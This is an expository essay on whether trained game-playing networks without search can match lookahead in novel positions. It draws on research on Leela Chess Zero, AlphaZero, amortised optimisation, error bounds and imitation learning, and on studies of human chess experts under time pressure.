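# Can learned intuition without search replace looking ahead in novel situations?

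## What is the difference between judging a move and looking ahead?

In chess, or any game in which one choice leads to another, a player can recognise a good move from long experience of similar positions, or can work out what would follow from each candidate move and compare the results. Chess players call the first intuition and the second calculation. Game-playing programs have counterparts of both, and researchers can switch off the calculation to see how well a program plays without it. This makes programs useful for studying how far intuition can replace calculation in positions unlike any met before.

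*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a chess puzzle as its running example. White can move a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. The chess program Leela Chess Zero contains a neural network that receives the board as input and outputs the knight move after a single run through its 15 layers. No software places the knight on g6 and examines the resulting board. A search program reaches the same move by making it on an internal board, generating Black's only reply, then generating White's next moves and finding the checkmate among them.

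Trained judgment can also fail where a short search would have caught the mistake. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) includes an online game in which the paper's network, playing Black, took a pawn on h3 with a bishop. White pushed the neighbouring pawn to g4, which opened the line from White's queen to the bishop and blocked the bishop's retreat, and White won the bishop. Foreseeing this loss requires looking ahead two moves by each side.

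### The working parts

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Leela's policy is a network that assigns a probability to every legal move; in the puzzle it might give 70% to the knight move, 10% to a rook move and a little to each of the others. A *value function* estimates how good a situation is for the player. The chess engine Stockfish reports this in hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues convert into a chance of winning. Under their formula, a one-pawn advantage gives about a 59% chance and a three-pawn advantage about 75%. A network computes move probabilities or a value estimate in a *forward pass*, one run from input to output through a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation for an endgame with only a few pieces as for the puzzle above.

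*Search*, or explicit lookahead, uses a model of the rules to generate possible future situations, evaluates them, and chooses an action based on the results. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the idea of combining a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and finds the same design in Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The classical method, minimax, tries all moves as many turns ahead as time allows and assumes that each side picks its best move.

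*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) is more selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the form used by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through a tree of moves. At every step it favours moves that have done well so far, that have a high probability under the policy, and that few earlier simulations have tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network estimates the position's value, and the program passes that estimate back up the path. The policy focuses the search on fewer moves, and the value estimates let the program evaluate a line without playing it to the end.

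A move's *visits* are the number of simulations that pass through it, and the total number of simulations for a decision measures the search effort. If 320 of a search's 400 simulations pass through the knight move, the search has in effect produced a new policy that gives this move a probability of 80%. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited move.

*Elo* points measure playing strength. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so a player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten game points for every one the opponent scores. Ratings compare players within one pool of opponents, so the same network can have quite different ratings against people and against other programs.

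### Solving the case, or learning the map

Behind the two treatments of the puzzle lies a general distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. *Direct optimisation* computes an answer for the case at hand:

choice(s) = arg max J(a; s), over the available actions a

Here s is the situation and J(a; s) is the score of action a in it, for example the chance of winning that a search finds after a. All the work falls at the moment of choice, and the next situation needs the whole computation again. *Amortised optimisation* instead learns a map from cases to answers, and afterwards only reads off the map:

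θ′ = arg min E[ L( f(s; θ), y(s) ) ], over θ, with s drawn from D

choice(s) = f(s; θ′)

The network f has adjustable parameters θ, and y(s) is the answer supplied for a training case s. L measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and E is the average over D, the distribution of training cases. When the network acts, it computes only the last line.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) explains that such methods suit settings where many similar problems must be solved, because they exploit the structure that the problems share. To amortise is to spread an upfront cost over time. The lecture slides *On amortized optimization for RL, Bayesian optimization, and biology* (Amos, 2025) compare solving a problem from scratch to slow thinking and predicting the solution to fast thinking. Solved examples are not strictly necessary, since *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022)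 describes a variant that drops y(s) and trains the network on the score J of its own outputs.

Ruoss and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish score every legal move in about 530 million positions, at 50 milliseconds a move, which would take a single machine about 24 years. Their largest network, trained on those scores, chooses a move in 57 milliseconds, while Stockfish takes about a second and a half to score all the moves in the same way. At those speeds, the network must choose roughly half a billion moves before the time it saves makes up for the original scoring alone.

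Training reduces the network's average error over the training distribution D but places no requirement on its error elsewhere, which matters in novel situations. The formula for direct optimisation does not include D, because it works from the rules of the case at hand. Few real searches are fully independent of a training distribution, however. A chess program can seldom search to the end of the game, so it usually scores the positions where its search stops with a learned value function, and those scores depend on the function's training distribution.

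### Where a search-free policy comes from

A *search-free policy* acts on the output of a trained network, with no search program exploring future moves. Most of the strong ones nevertheless owe their training to search. AlphaZero plays games against itself, choosing each move by MCTS with 800 simulations, and then adjusts its network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's predicted value v with the actual result z (win, draw or loss). The second compares the network's move probabilities p with π, the share of search visits each move received, and is smallest when the two agree. The third keeps the parameters small. The network therefore learns to give immediately the answer that the search reached after 800 simulations. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better results and so supplies better targets.

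Anthony, Tian and Barber called this kind of loop Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), with the tree search as the expert and the network as the apprentice. A search finds strong moves from one position but, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, learns nothing that carries over to another. The network is meant to learn patterns that apply across positions.

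*Distillation* needs no loop: it trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower procedure. The Leela network in the puzzle above learned from searches that an earlier Leela model had run. Ruoss and colleagues distilled Stockfish, and they tried three targets:

- the value of each move, where the network receives a board and a move and predicts the chance of winning, and the policy plays the move with the highest prediction;
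- the value of each position, where the policy plays whichever move leaves the opponent worst off;
- Stockfish's preferred move itself, which the network learns to name directly (behavioural cloning).

Cloning throws information away, since the training data no longer show whether the runner-up was nearly as good or lost a queen.

A search-free policy has therefore usually been trained with the help of search. The remaining question is whether the program also needs search when it acts. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the effects of search during training and search while acting in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. They tested it on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and Go on a small board, using a scale on which an untrained network scored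 0% and the full program 100%. A version that learned with only one step of lookahead reached a median of 46.7%. A version that used full search throughout training and none afterwards reached 90.3%. On most tasks, then, search helped mainly during training. Small-board Go was one of two exceptions where search while acting still made a large difference.

### What "without search" can mean

Writers use the phrase for at least three conditions, and a system can meet one without meeting the others.

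The plainest condition is that no search program runs. Leela's policy network, used alone, satisfies it.

A stricter condition is that no computation repeats, so the network has one forward pass and cannot compute for longer. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built an agent that meets the plain condition but not the stricter one. Its network runs the same block of layers several times before each action, and it learned from reward alone, with no search in training either. After full training, it solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest of three sets from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible. In a separate measurement, an agent of this kind solved considerably more levels when given extra steps to compute before its first action.

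The strictest condition for judging a move without looking ahead is that the network forms no internal representation of future moves, which is hard to check from outside. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's network represents future moves in some positions and that its output depends on them. They call this *learned look-ahead* and distinguish it from search, by which they mean comparing several lines of play. They tested for only one line.

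Guez and colleagues conclude from cases like these that if planning means foresight, it should be judged by behaviour: whether a system copes with a vast range of layouts, learns from little data and improves with thinking time. On that view, a network that copied a planner perfectly would itself be planning. That is a fair use of the word "planning", but defining it by its effects assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a system without search still shows foresight in unfamiliar situations. It is safer to define search by its mechanism and then measure foresight. "Search-free" therefore means only that no search program runs, however long the network computes and whatever it represents.

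Even this definition leaves borderline cases. A policy that scores every legal move runs its network about 30 times in a typical position and compares the results, but it never generates a future board. A policy that scores every position one move away does generate future boards, using the rules of chess as its model, so it is technically a search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues class both as searchless. Playing without search, in their sense, can also take as long as searching. In their timings, Leela's value network took 117 milliseconds per position to score the possible moves one after another, about the same as Leela's full search with 400 simulations, while the policy network took 4. In live games, their own player tended to switch between winning plans when it gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, so the researchers had Stockfish confirm the win and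 choose among the five.

### Grades of novelty

"Novel" is at least as vague a word. In one sense, nearly every chess game soon becomes novel, because it reaches a board that is in no database. Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on games from a different month than the training games, and 14.7% of the test boards also occurred in the training set, most of them from the opening. The other 85% were new to the networks but typical of everyday games on the same website. Success on those boards rules out plain memorisation, but it doesn't show how the networks would perform outside D.

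An unusual combination of familiar parts is more demanding. The pieces move as usual, but a regularity that holds almost everywhere breaks down. In the puzzle, giving away a knight wins immediately, though it is a mistake in most positions. When Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, the share in which the opponent's reply lands on the square just moved to, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, rose from 47% to 83%. The weaker network seems to have had the most trouble where the usual rule against giving up material no longer held.

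Rules or goals can change as well. Fischer random chess makes only a mild change, shuffling the back-rank pieces at the start of the game, yet it lowered the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network by about 500 Elo points. In a variant where the first player to lose every piece wins, most of what a chess network has learned about the value of positions would be wrong. A search program could apply the new rules and the new definition of a win immediately, but this would help little in positions where it still had to rely on the old value function.

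These last two grades are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the situations that the training data made likely. A case that an opponent has chosen to cause failure need not be off-distribution and may look ordinary. A high average score offers little protection against such an opponent, who needs only one position in which the network goes wrong and can return to it in game after game. Ruoss and colleagues could not rule this out for their own player, which always gives the same answer for the same board, so they added a little randomness to its first five moves to block the simplest exploits.

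## What does looking ahead add in principle?

Reinforcement learning theory, the mathematics of choosing actions for long-run reward, gives a precise answer for problems in which a reward can arrive at every step and later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 point a step, the total can't exceed 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 points. A program with an imperfect value function loses some of those points, and looking further ahead with a correct model of the rules limits the loss.

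### A bound on the loss

Let V*(s) be the most reward obtainable from situation s, and let V(s) be the program's estimate of it, which is off by at most ε in every situation. Looking one step ahead produces a new estimate, BV:

(BV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the situation that follows. The action that looks best under V has the same immediate reward whether it is scored with V or V*, so the two scores differ only by γ times the difference between V and V* at s′. Since V* equals its own one-step lookahead, BV is off by at most γε. Applying B again lowers the limit to γ²ε. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the full proof.

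Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that choosing by h steps of lookahead is the same as applying B to the value function h − 1 times and then choosing by one step of lookahead. So we only need to work out the loss from a one-step choice that uses an estimate with error ξ = γ^(h−1) ε.

At worst, the situation after the best action looks ξ too bad and the situation after some other action looks ξ too good. Both errors lie one step ahead, so the wrong choice gives up at most 2γξ. The same thing can happen at every later step, at a discount, and the total is 2γξ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γξ/(1 − γ), a result that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states as a lemma. Putting in the value of ξ gives

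loss ≤ 2γ^h ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 3.8 points at h = 1, 2.4 at h = 10 and 0.31 at h = 50, out of a possible 20. At h = 1, an error of 0.1 can lead to a loss of 3.8 points because the program can lose up to 0.19 at each choice, and these losses add up.

Looking ten steps ahead instead of one tightens the guarantee by only about a third and takes far more computation. The guarantee assumes that the program examines every line, and a game with 30 legal moves per position has about 590 trillion lines of ten moves. Practical programs examine only some lines, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

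But this is a worst case, and the actual loss can be zero. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with a discount and finitely many situations and actions, a long enough lookahead gives optimal choices however wrong the value function is. For example, with the numbers above, 28 steps are enough if the best action is always better than the rest by at least 0.05 points, because the remaining error is then too small to make another action look better.

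Training places no limit on ε, the largest error anywhere, so ε may be large in novel situations. Suppose it is 1 instead of 0.1. The bound for one-step choice rises to 38 points, which guarantees nothing when only 20 are available, but the bound for 50 steps is only 3.1. The basic theoretical case for search in novel situations is that the factor γ^h does not depend on what the network trained on, because the model of the rules is correct everywhere.

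### Chess has no discount

In chess the discount factor γ is 1, because a win on move 60 is worth as much as a win on move 20. Applying the Bellman operator B then no longer shrinks the error, and the bound has a zero in its denominator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the gap between AlphaZero's network alone and the network with search as a factor of γ raised to the search depth. For chess that factor is 1 at any depth, so it can't explain why search helps.

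Weaker bounds hold without a discount. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), a paper on safe control, shows that one-step choice may lose 2ε at each of N steps, for a total of 2Nε. For a game of 40 moves and an error of 0.1 in the chance of winning, the bound is 8 wins, which is uninformative because a player can lose at most one win per game. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers values computed backwards from a fixed end in jumps of h steps, with an error of up to ε in each jump, and bounds the loss over H steps by 2Hε/h. Ten-step lookahead therefore divides the bound by ten. This is useful, but the bound shrinks much more slowly than it would geometrically, and a chess network's values are not computed this way.

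A simpler argument applies to a single chess move. Minimax passes the values at the ends of its lines back up unchanged, taking the highest on the player's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. If the end values are off by at most δ, so is the value of every candidate move, and the chosen move is at most 2δ worse than the best one. This limit doesn't depend on search depth. Search helps in chess when it reaches positions whose values have a smaller δ than those immediately ahead.

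Looking ahead can help by reaching the end of the game, where δ is zero. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, checkmate is only three half-moves away. Looking ahead can also reach positions that the evaluator judges more accurately. In the online game where the network lost its bishop on h3, the danger was hard to see on the board, but after two moves by each side, counting the pieces revealed it. Looking ahead may not reach either kind of position. The evaluator may misjudge the position at the end of a line for the same reason it misjudges the current one, and some attacks on Go programs still work when the programs search.

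### Mistakes that lead away from the training data

So far we have assumed that ε is a fixed limit, wherever the policy leads. But a network that learned by copying an expert may get worse as it goes, because it was trained only on situations the expert reaches, and its first mistake can take it outside them.

Ross and Bagnell worked out the cost in 2010. Suppose that the copy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's situations, so that ε is now a rate of mistakes, and that a wrong step costs at most 1 point. At every step there is a chance ε of leaving the expert's path, after which the copy may get all the remaining steps wrong. Over T steps the expected loss is therefore at most about

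ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the result as the smaller of T and εT², up to a constant, and explains that T is squared because the learner cannot recover from its mistakes.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, εT² is 25 points out of a possible 50. If each mistake affected only its own step, the loss would be εT, or half a point. In the real worst case, a copy's first mistake ruins everything after it, and the copy loses about 11 points on average, even though it makes no mistakes in six runs out of ten. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) reports that Ross and Bagnell also proved that the quadratic relationship cannot be improved for plain copying.

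*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains again with these examples added. This can reduce the loss to the order of εT. The researchers tried it on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. AlphaZero's training has a similar advantage because its search supplies the answers for positions from the program's own games.

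The lower figure depends on mistakes being recoverable. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) puts the loss on the order of μT instead of T², where μ limits the loss from one mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. In the example, the loss is half a point if μ = 1 and 5 points if μ = 10. A chess player who has lost the queen for nothing will usually lose the game even if an expert takes over. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that many researchers have seen DAgger do better than plain copying, but cautions that the gains may have causes other than the length of the run, such as better internal representations.

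Search at the moment of choice avoids part of this problem, because it works from the current situation, however the program got there.

### Why learned errors should lean towards the usual answer

These bounds allow errors in any direction, but there is good reason to expect a learned map to treat rare cases like the common ones they resemble. Training minimises the average error over the training distribution, so a kind of case that makes up 0.1% of that distribution gets only 0.1% of the weight. A network without the capacity to get every case right therefore does best by prioritising accuracy on the common ones.

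Dasgupta, Gershman and colleagues built a theory of human judgment on this idea in *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020). They argue that people infer probabilities from evidence partly through *amortised inference*, which means relying on a *recognition model*, a learned map from problems to answers. Because the map's capacity is limited, it is more accurate for problems that a person meets often.

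The theory accounts for two well-known biases that seem to contradict each other. In *base-rate neglect*, people give too little weight to how common something is. If a disease affects one person in a thousand and a test is right 99% of the time, a positive result means only about a 9% chance of having the disease, but many people guess far higher. In *conservatism*, people change their minds too little in response to evidence. On the amortised account, people learn to neglect whichever was less informative in the problems they are used to, the base rates or the evidence. Dasgupta, Gershman and colleagues report an experiment in which changing the mix of problems shifted people between the two errors.

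That experiment is better support than the biases themselves, because the biases have other explanations. For instance, *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* derives both biases from limited attention, which people divide between prior information and evidence. This explanation doesn't involve a learned map from problems to answers.

A related theory gives the pull towards the usual an exact form. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* limits how much information about the situation can influence the action. The best policy under that limit gives action a in situation s a probability proportional to

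P(a) × exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s, P(a) is how often the agent takes that action across all situations, and β increases with the agent's capacity. Suppose an agent takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, then meets a rare situation where the less common action is better by 1 point. With β = 1, it picks the better action only 23% of the time. With β = 5, it does so 94% of the time. When capacity is low, the policy that performs best on average usually chooses wrongly in this rare situation.

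Artificial networks can also drift towards a standard answer for a different reason. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to approach the best answer a network could give without using the input. The team traced this to signals that shrink in the later layers when an input does not fit the patterns in the network's weights. Constants in the layers then determine most of the output.

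The default answer depends on the training. Kang and colleagues trained one network with a reward of 1 point for a correct label, a penalty of 4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best answer without seeing the image was therefore to abstain, and unfamiliar images pushed the network towards abstaining. For a chess value function, the best answer without seeing the position would be roughly the average result, and a network that defaulted to it would rate a forced win as an even game. However, the team did not test game-playing networks, and they found exceptions to the pattern, including inputs designed to fool the network. Chess networks may show a pull towards the usual in some positions, where a checkmate is the leading move at a middle layer but a more ordinary move has overtaken it by the last layer.

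### A fixed number of steps

Even with unlimited training data, a forward pass could still perform only a fixed number of dependent steps, because the network has a fixed number of layers. Doing more calculations at once within each layer doesn't change this. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Sudoku. A solver can fill many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so working on many at once helps little.

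The standard formal example is computing the output of a circuit of logic gates, where a program can't evaluate a gate until it has evaluated the gates that feed into it. Networks with fixed depth, limited numerical precision and a width that grows only moderately with the input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which need a constant number of parallel steps. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the circuit problem lies outside this class. Liu and colleagues also construct decision problems in which even an approximately optimal policy needs a long chain of computation. Extra width can sometimes make up for missing depth, but the width may have to grow exponentially, and with it the number of training examples.

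Experiments with language models are consistent with this. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which adds a forward pass for every piece of text it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer with T such steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, and finds large gains in accuracy on circuit evaluation and repeated squaring. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), written steps improved results on serial problems but not on problems in TC⁰. The paper also cites an earlier test of OpenAI's programming model Codex, whose success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation in a chain.

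Strictly, the theorems imply nothing about chess, because they concern problems that grow in size and a chessboard always has 64 squares. In principle, a table listing the best move for every position would give perfect play in a single step, but it would be too large to build. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the number of states in Go, for example, at about 10^170, far too many for any table. A real network therefore has to compress, and the depth argument gives a reason to expect trouble with long forced lines in which every move depends on the one before.

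Liu and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The theorems concern the hardest cases, and a shallow method may handle most of the cases that arise in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough. A policy trained on ordinary games can benefit from both, but they are less safe to assume in novel situations, which differ from those games. In data the paper takes from earlier work on the board game Hex, more tree search improved play at every level of training, and only programs that searched while playing reached perfect play.

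### When looking further makes the choice worse

Searching deeper can also lead to worse decisions. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which this happens with minimax search, an effect called *lookahead pathology*. The effect is consistent with the bound above, which limits the loss at each depth but doesn't imply that every extra step reduces the loss.

A small calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose an evaluator labels positions as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. A player is in a lost position with 30 legal moves, all of which lose. Without lookahead, the position looks won 10% of the time. With one step of lookahead, the search picks the move with the highest value, so the position looks won if the evaluator mislabels any of the 30 resulting positions, which happens 96% of the time.

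Looking further ahead usually does less harm in real games, because positions close together tend to have similar values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises later work by Nau and colleagues, who found the harmful effect strongest when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value and when the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. They saw the effect in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread in real games.

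Nguyen and Ramanujan then looked for the effect in a standard form of MCTS. They used artificial games in which they could set what share of the alternatives to the best move would throw away a won position, and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 steps on 500 games for each setting. When every alternative was a losing blunder, more search eventually lowered accuracy under all the other settings. When 90% were blunders, the effect depended on the number of moves and on how evenly the search spread its effort, and at 50% it almost disappeared. They also proved that a search that spreads its effort too evenly can go wrong even with a perfect evaluator, because it averages the results of good and bad replies. In 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives changed which side was winning. This makes the result relevant to chess, but chess lacks the random structure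 of the artificial games, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications.

Search can also rely on a wrong model. A chess program is given the rules, but a robot usually has to learn how its surroundings respond. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives an error bound in which the term for the value function's error shrinks as the lookahead gets longer, while the term for the model's error grows. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a value error of 0.1, rewards of at most 1 per step, and a model that puts 0.1% of the probability on the wrong next situations, going from 1 to 50 steps of lookahead lowers the value term from 0.095 to 0.008 and raises the model term from 0.02 to 0.35. The model term is the larger of the two from five steps on.

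A learned model may still generalize better to new situations than a learned value function, because rules are often simpler than their consequences. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tested this in nine-cell mazes. The training data covered every maze with one wall, plus limited experience from two mazes with two walls. In one test, the experience from the two-wall mazes followed only the path to the goal. An agent that learned values directly from the data failed, apparently because it carried over preferences from the one-wall mazes. Agents succeeded when they first learned a model and then trained their value function on experience the model generated. To predict the result of a move, the model needed only the agent's position and whether a wall blocked the next cell, and that rule was the same in every maze.

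With no data from the two-wall mazes, every agent failed, including those with a model. Those agents had used the model only during training, to generate experience starting from situations in the data, so their value functions were never trained on the new layouts. Young and colleagues expect that planning with the model when choosing an action would have helped, because the agent could have worked out how to respond to a layout it had never seen.

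## How well do human experts play when they have no time to calculate?

Researchers can't switch off a grandmaster's calculation as they can a program's search. Psychologists have instead asked players to think aloud, given them less time for a game, or shown them a position for only a few seconds. Most of this work concerns chess, where Elo ratings measure skill precisely and experts have spent years on similar positions.

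### What masters do differently

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including some of the world's best grandmasters, to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters found better moves than strong amateurs did and decided sooner, but de Groot saw no clear difference in how many positions they examined or how far ahead they looked. *Role of pattern recognition and search in expert decision making* (Gobet, 2004) notes that even the grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations. An average middlegame position has about 1.8 billion legal continuations six half-moves long.

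De Groot tested only a few players at each level. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the test on 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels. He used one of de Groot's positions and gave each player up to 30 minutes to choose a move.

| Average per player | Masters (Elo 2200–2450) | Experts (2000–2200) | Class A (1800–2000) | Class B (1600–1800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
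| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Depth of lines, in half-moves | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes of orientation before searching | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The differences in the number of positions were not statistically significant, but those in the other three rows were. Masters examined about as many positions as class A players, but they considered half as many first moves and followed the lines further. Masters looked only about two half-moves deeper than class B players, even though, under the Elo formula, the average master in this group would score 97% against the average class B player.

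A class A player calculated the deepest line, at 23 half-moves. Gobet suspects the player couldn't judge the positions along the way and so kept going until the board was simple enough to understand. A master can often stop calculating much earlier.

Gobet also found that ratings accounted for 29% of the variance in move quality among players, and still accounted for 18% after he controlled for how deeply and widely each player had searched. Something besides the amount of search therefore helped the stronger players. It may have been recognition, but it could also have been more accurate calculation, and the result comes from a single position.

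The strongest players may even search less. In a study by Pertti Saariluoma that Gobet cites, masters examined an average of 52 positions in tactical problems, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23. Two players are weak evidence, but de Groot's grandmasters also searched less than his masters.

### Patterns or search?

William Chase and Herbert Simon offered an explanation in 1973. In their theory, a master has learned tens of thousands of *chunks*, groups of pieces that often occur together. Recognising a chunk brings to mind moves that tend to work there. The master imagines playing one of them and recognises new chunks on the imagined board, which suggest the next move. The theory also explains why masters can reproduce a position almost perfectly after a brief look: they remember a few chunks instead of two dozen separate pieces.

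Chase and Simon thought that masters needed to look ahead. Gobet and Simon (1998) stress in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that recognition guides the search at every step. AlphaZero's policy guides its tree search in a similar way.

The psychologist Dennis Holding gave search the larger role in his theory, SEEK, which attributes chess skill to search, evaluation and general knowledge. He argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect differences in search depth, and he pointed to later studies that found some. In a 1982 experiment, he and Reynolds used random arrangements of pieces, which contain few familiar patterns. Stronger players remembered these boards no better than weaker players did, but they searched more effectively for the best move.

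Gobet and Simon reply that a test of memory for the position on the board is irrelevant, because players may recognise patterns in the later positions they imagine. This is possible, since a few moves can make an odd position more ordinary. But the reply also makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any successful search could have been helped by a pattern the player recognised during it.

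They accepted Holding's criticism on two other points. In the original theory, chunks were too small to hold much strategic knowledge, and experts stored new information too slowly. In the revised version, common chunks grow into *templates*, larger patterns with open slots that a player can quickly fill with the details of the current position. Gobet and Simon found that the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters contained up to 17 pieces on average.

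Both sides accepted that experts recognise patterns and also look ahead, but disagreed about which matters more. Time pressure seemed a good way to test this, because recognition takes a moment and a long calculation can take minutes.

### Taking the time away

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played a national team of about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He played only slightly below his tournament rating, and Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition plays a much larger part in top-level chess than looking ahead does.

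In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet later added four more matches and put Kasparov's median performance at 2682, close to the peak ratings of de Groot's strongest grandmasters. The results varied a good deal, with the middle half spanning about 200 points. The comparison measures how much the shortage of time weakened Kasparov's play, because he had to divide his time among the boards while each opponent had only one game to think about.

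Blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, provides many more games but addresses a different question, which is how closely results in fast games match players' ordinary ratings. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared the two in three samples of blitz tournaments. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in rating, although the players had less than 5% of the usual time.

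Burns's 81% is the square of a correlation of 0.9 between blitz results and ratings. It measures how well blitz results predict ratings, not how much of their skill players keep in blitz. If the ratings in a group typically differ from the average by 200 points, predictions based on blitz would typically miss by about 87 points. *Speed Chess Study Proves Practice Makes Perfect*, a popular article, misinterprets the figure. The version that TheRealThreat posted on Chess.com says that champions with 5% of the normal time "still performed at 81 percent of their rated skill level".

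If playing fast lowered everyone's playing strength by 500 points, a player who was 200 points ahead of another would still be 200 points ahead. The correlation between fast and slow playing strength would be perfect, even though everyone played far worse. Everyone in a blitz tournament is short of time, so the results can't reveal such a loss. The same article reports Burns as saying that even the world's best players could lose if they had five minutes and their opponents had two hours.

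The correlation also stays perfect if every rating gap between players shrinks by half, even though a player who is 200 points ahead would then score 64% instead of 76%. Burns expected gaps to shrink somewhat when players have less time to search, and to shrink less among stronger players. He found evidence for both.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, looked for the same levelling in games on an online chess server and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits tightened. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important to strong players as to weak ones, which conflicts with Burns's finding that the effect fades at higher levels. However, players can also lose fast games through a slip of the hand or by running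 out of time, so lost calculation may not explain all of the levelling.

Another difficulty is that blitz players still calculate, contrary to the usual assumption. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (Chang and Lane, 2016) found that players make many moves very quickly but spend considerable time on the key ones, and that stronger players calculate more and better. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) adds that the same is probably true of simultaneous games. If so, Burns's correlation partly reflects skill at calculating, and Kasparov's results do not isolate recognition either.

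In 2003, Chabris and Hearst compared how often grandmasters blundered in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six editions of a grandmaster tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds a move on average. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes a move. A chess program classed a move as a blunder if it was worse than the best move by about 1.5 pawns or more. According to Gobet, the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones, which is 0.20 and 0.27 blunders per player in a 40-move game.

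The Monaco players also played blindfold games, without sight of the board, at about the same fast speed. Their rate in these games was 7.63, not reliably different from their rate with the board in view.

Chabris and Hearst saw the rise in errors as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had thought. Gobet draws the opposite conclusion because the players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time. He would expect a much larger rise if search were the key to their skill. He admits that without a numerical prediction from either theory, nobody can say whether 36.5% is a large increase.

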